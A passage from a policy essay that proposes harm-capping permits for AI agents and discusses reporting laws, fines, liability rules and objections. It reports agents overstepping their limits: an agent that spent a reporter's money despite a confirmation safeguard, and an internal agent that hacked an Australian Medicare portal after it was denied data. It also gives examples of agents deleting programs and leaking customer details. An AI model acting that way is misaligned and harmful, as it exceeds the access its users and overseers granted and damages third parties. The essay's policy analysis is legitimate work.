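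Numerical limits are more practical for small, frequent harms. Showing with the same confidence that agents cause at most one harm in 10,000 tasks takes about 30,000 tasks without harm. A fleet that handles a million tasks a month would complete that many in a day, although somebody would still have to check that the tasks were harmless.

### What AI law already requires

Existing AI laws require some of what a permit system would need, such as reports and audits, but they target much larger harms. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the models trained with the most computing power. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets the usual deadline at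 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028.

The EU's AI Act uses a broader category, the "serious incident", which covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report these incidents without undue delay. The Act also gives providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, 15 days to report, but Axios notes that the main rules for those systems have yet to take effect.

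| Harm | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| An agent spends $31 on eggs without permission | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| An agent deletes 200 running programs | Not reportable | Probably not, unless the damage to property is serious |
| An agent emails a customer's details to a stranger | Not reportable | Probably not |
| A developer loses control of a model and someone is injured | Reportable | Reportable if the injury is serious |

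*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes the real egg purchase, in which OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money in February 2025 despite a safeguard that should have made it ask first. Other laws cover some of the gaps. For example, EU data-protection law generally requires a company to tell the authorities about a leak of personal data within 72 hours, whether a person or an agent caused it. But nobody has to report a deleted folder or a duplicate payment, which are the kinds of harm a budget would mostly cover.

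### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia shows what happens to a limit when reports arrive late. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked some safeguards of the public models, was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government institute and then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from documents tabled in parliament:

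| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

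OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. It said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or deleted anything. Australia's prime minister complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

The same delay would undermine a budget for permitted harms, though no harm budget should cover a break-in. Suppose an operator may cause 100 harms a year and its agents cause them at a rate of 200 a year. They reach the limit after six months. If the regulator learns of each harm 83 days late, the total will be about 145 by the time it can act.

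A reporting deadline that starts at discovery does not make discovery any faster. If SB 53's 15-day deadline had applied, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did, but the 54 days before discovery would still have passed. A permit would therefore also need to require its holder to search for harm, for example by reviewing each week's logs by the end of the next week, and to tell the victim as well as the regulator. With both requirements, Services Australia could have closed the hole in its portal in June.

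### What could follow a breach of the limit

Suspension is the strongest response and, for software, the quickest. It also hurts innocent customers, because a company whose agents run its payroll can't easily do without them. California's partial restrictions are a better model. The DMV can reduce a driverless fleet's size or hours, or require a human in the car again. For agents, a regulator could withdraw permission to delete files but still let them read files, or require a person to approve each payment.

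Fines work only if they reflect the chance of getting caught. To make an operator take the full harm into account, the fine has to be

fine = harm ÷ detection probability

If a duplicate charge costs a customer $50 and auditors find one in ten such charges, the fine should be $500. A flat maximum can be too small for a large company. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

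Compensation goes to the person harmed, so it should be due for every harm, including those within the limit. The prospect of higher insurance premiums gives operators a reason to be careful before they reach any limit, but premiums adjust slowly, usually at renewal. An operator could double its rate of harm after a model update in January and pay the old premium until December.

### Strict liability or negligence?

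Under strict liability, a company pays for all the harm its agents cause. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable precautions. In an invented example, an agent's task is worth $1.50 to its operator and causes an average of $3 of harm to strangers. A confirmation step that costs $1 per task would reduce the average harm to $1.

Under negligence, the operator adds the step, since a court would expect it to spend $1 to prevent $2 of harm. It then owes nothing for the harm that remains. It keeps $0.50 per task while strangers lose $1, so it runs as many tasks as it can. Under strict liability, it would pay for both the step and the remaining harm, lose $0.50 on each task and stop running them. The legal economist Steven Shavell made the general point in 1980 that both rules encourage care, but only strict liability makes a company consider how much of the activity to do.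 Where courts stick to negligence, a cap on total harm can limit the amount of activity.

In the United States, victims would probably have to show that a company was careless in testing, releasing or monitoring its model, and nobody has settled what careful practice is. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable if the courts regard AI as socially useful. Haykel adds that US courts usually treat software as a service, so the ordinary rules on defective products don't apply to it. He also points out that agents may do harm without gross negligence in their design, and that under a negligence rule the victims could get nothing.

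Proving fault may be easier than it sounds. Anat Lior, another law professor, argues that a court can infer fault when a driverless car runs a red light, without examining its software. A court could likewise infer fault when an agent deletes a customer's account without being asked.

The EU is moving towards strict liability. From December 2026, its new product-liability directive will cover software, and consumers will have to prove only that the product was defective and caused the damage, not that anyone was negligent. Destruction of personal files qualifies as damage under the directive, but loss of data that people use for work does not, so most losses from office agents would fall outside it.

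Whichever rule applies, a victim has to know whom to sue. Axios lists several possible defendants, including the model's maker, the cloud provider, the company that deployed the agent and the user. A permit could simplify this by naming one holder who pays the victim first and then recovers the money from anyone else at fault.

### Should a permit protect its holder from lawsuits?

A wildlife permit exempts its holder from the ban on take, and the animals have no claims for damages that it could remove. A permit for agent harm could remove people's claims. If a permit for 100 lost files a month also blocked lawsuits, the owners of those files would bear the losses from somebody else's automation.

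The case for protection is that it encourages openness. A company that expects every incident report to become evidence against it will write as few as possible. Haykel describes proposals to offer immunity in return for independent audits and disclosure, as well as no-fault schemes, which pay victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. The US vaccine injury programme combines elements of both. Since 1988, people who believe a covered vaccine injured them have had to apply to a federal fund, financed by a tax on each dose, before they can sue the manufacturer.

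A similar fund for agents could be cheap. If a fleet causes 100 harms in a million tasks and the average loss is $200, a levy of two cents per task would cover the payments, but not administrative costs. A flat levy would give careful operators no advantage, so the rate should depend on each operator's record.

The best compromise is probably a permit that protects its holder from fines for harms within the limit but leaves it liable to compensate the people harmed. California takes a similar approach to driverless cars. A company needs a permit and must also show that it can pay court judgments through insurance, a bond or its own funds. The holder should lose its protection from fines if it hides incidents or leaves a known fault in place.

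### Objections to licensing harm

Some people will object that permits legitimize harm. An operator could answer a complaint by saying that it stayed within its limit, and the public might come to accept losses that it now regards as failures. But refusing to issue permits would not prevent these losses, because agents already cause them, and in most cases nobody limits or even counts them. The objection is stronger if regulators approve every application, and the record of section 7 consultations under the Endangered Species Act suggests that they might.

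A penalty can also weaken the sense that an act is wrong. In "A Fine Is a Price" (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $3, for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals roughly doubled. When the centres dropped the fine 12 weeks later, parents went on arriving late just as often. They had apparently begun to see lateness as a service they could buy, and they kept this view after the fine ended.

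The Haifa study was small and the fine was low, so it doesn't show that large penalties fail. Companies may also feel less guilt than parents. But an engineer who now investigates a lost file as a mistake might treat it as routine use of the allowance once there is one. A permit can counter this by requiring an explanation for each serious harm, even when the total is low. Its holder can also risk losing it for repeated harm, whereas the Haifa parents could be late every day without losing their child's daycare place.

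A harder objection is that outsiders haven't consented to the risk. Pedestrians haven't consented to driverless cars either, and the usual justification is that an accountable public body made the decision after hearing objections. An operator or insurer can't offer that justification. Either could reasonably set limits on harm to the operator's own property, but a public regulator should set the limits on harm to outsiders, with full compensation for those harmed. Even then, some victims will think nobody had the right to accept the risk for them.

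Limits may also loosen under pressure from industry, as Hawaii's turtle caps have. Rules for driverless cars could loosen in a similar way under the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress that, according to Sidley, would bar states from restricting automated driving systems whose manufacturers have developed a safety case. Raising a limit is sometimes justified, since better backups may make the same number of deletions less harmful. A regulator could require published evidence of such improvements before raising any limit, and let the increase expire after a year unless new data support it.

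The last objection is that an industry-wide cap could hurt competition by favouring large operators. If a regulator sets one total and operators draw on it freely, the largest can use most of it before the others start. Sharing it in proportion to tasks still favours large operators, because small ones are more likely to exceed their share by chance. Suppose every operator's agents cause an average of one harm in 10,000 tasks, failures are independent, and each operator gets an allowance 20% above what it expects. An operator with eight million tasks a month expects 800 harms and may cause 960, which it will almost never exceed. One with 100,000 tasks expects ten and may cause 12, which it will exceed about one month in five.

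Small operators therefore need a wider margin, or a longer period over which to average. They could also pool their allowances through an insurer, which would have a reason to watch all of them. An auction would raise money for victims, but the richest companies could buy up the allowances and shut out competitors. None of these schemes limits total harm unless the regulator also decides how to treat new operators, because the total grows with the industry if each newcomer gets its own allowance.
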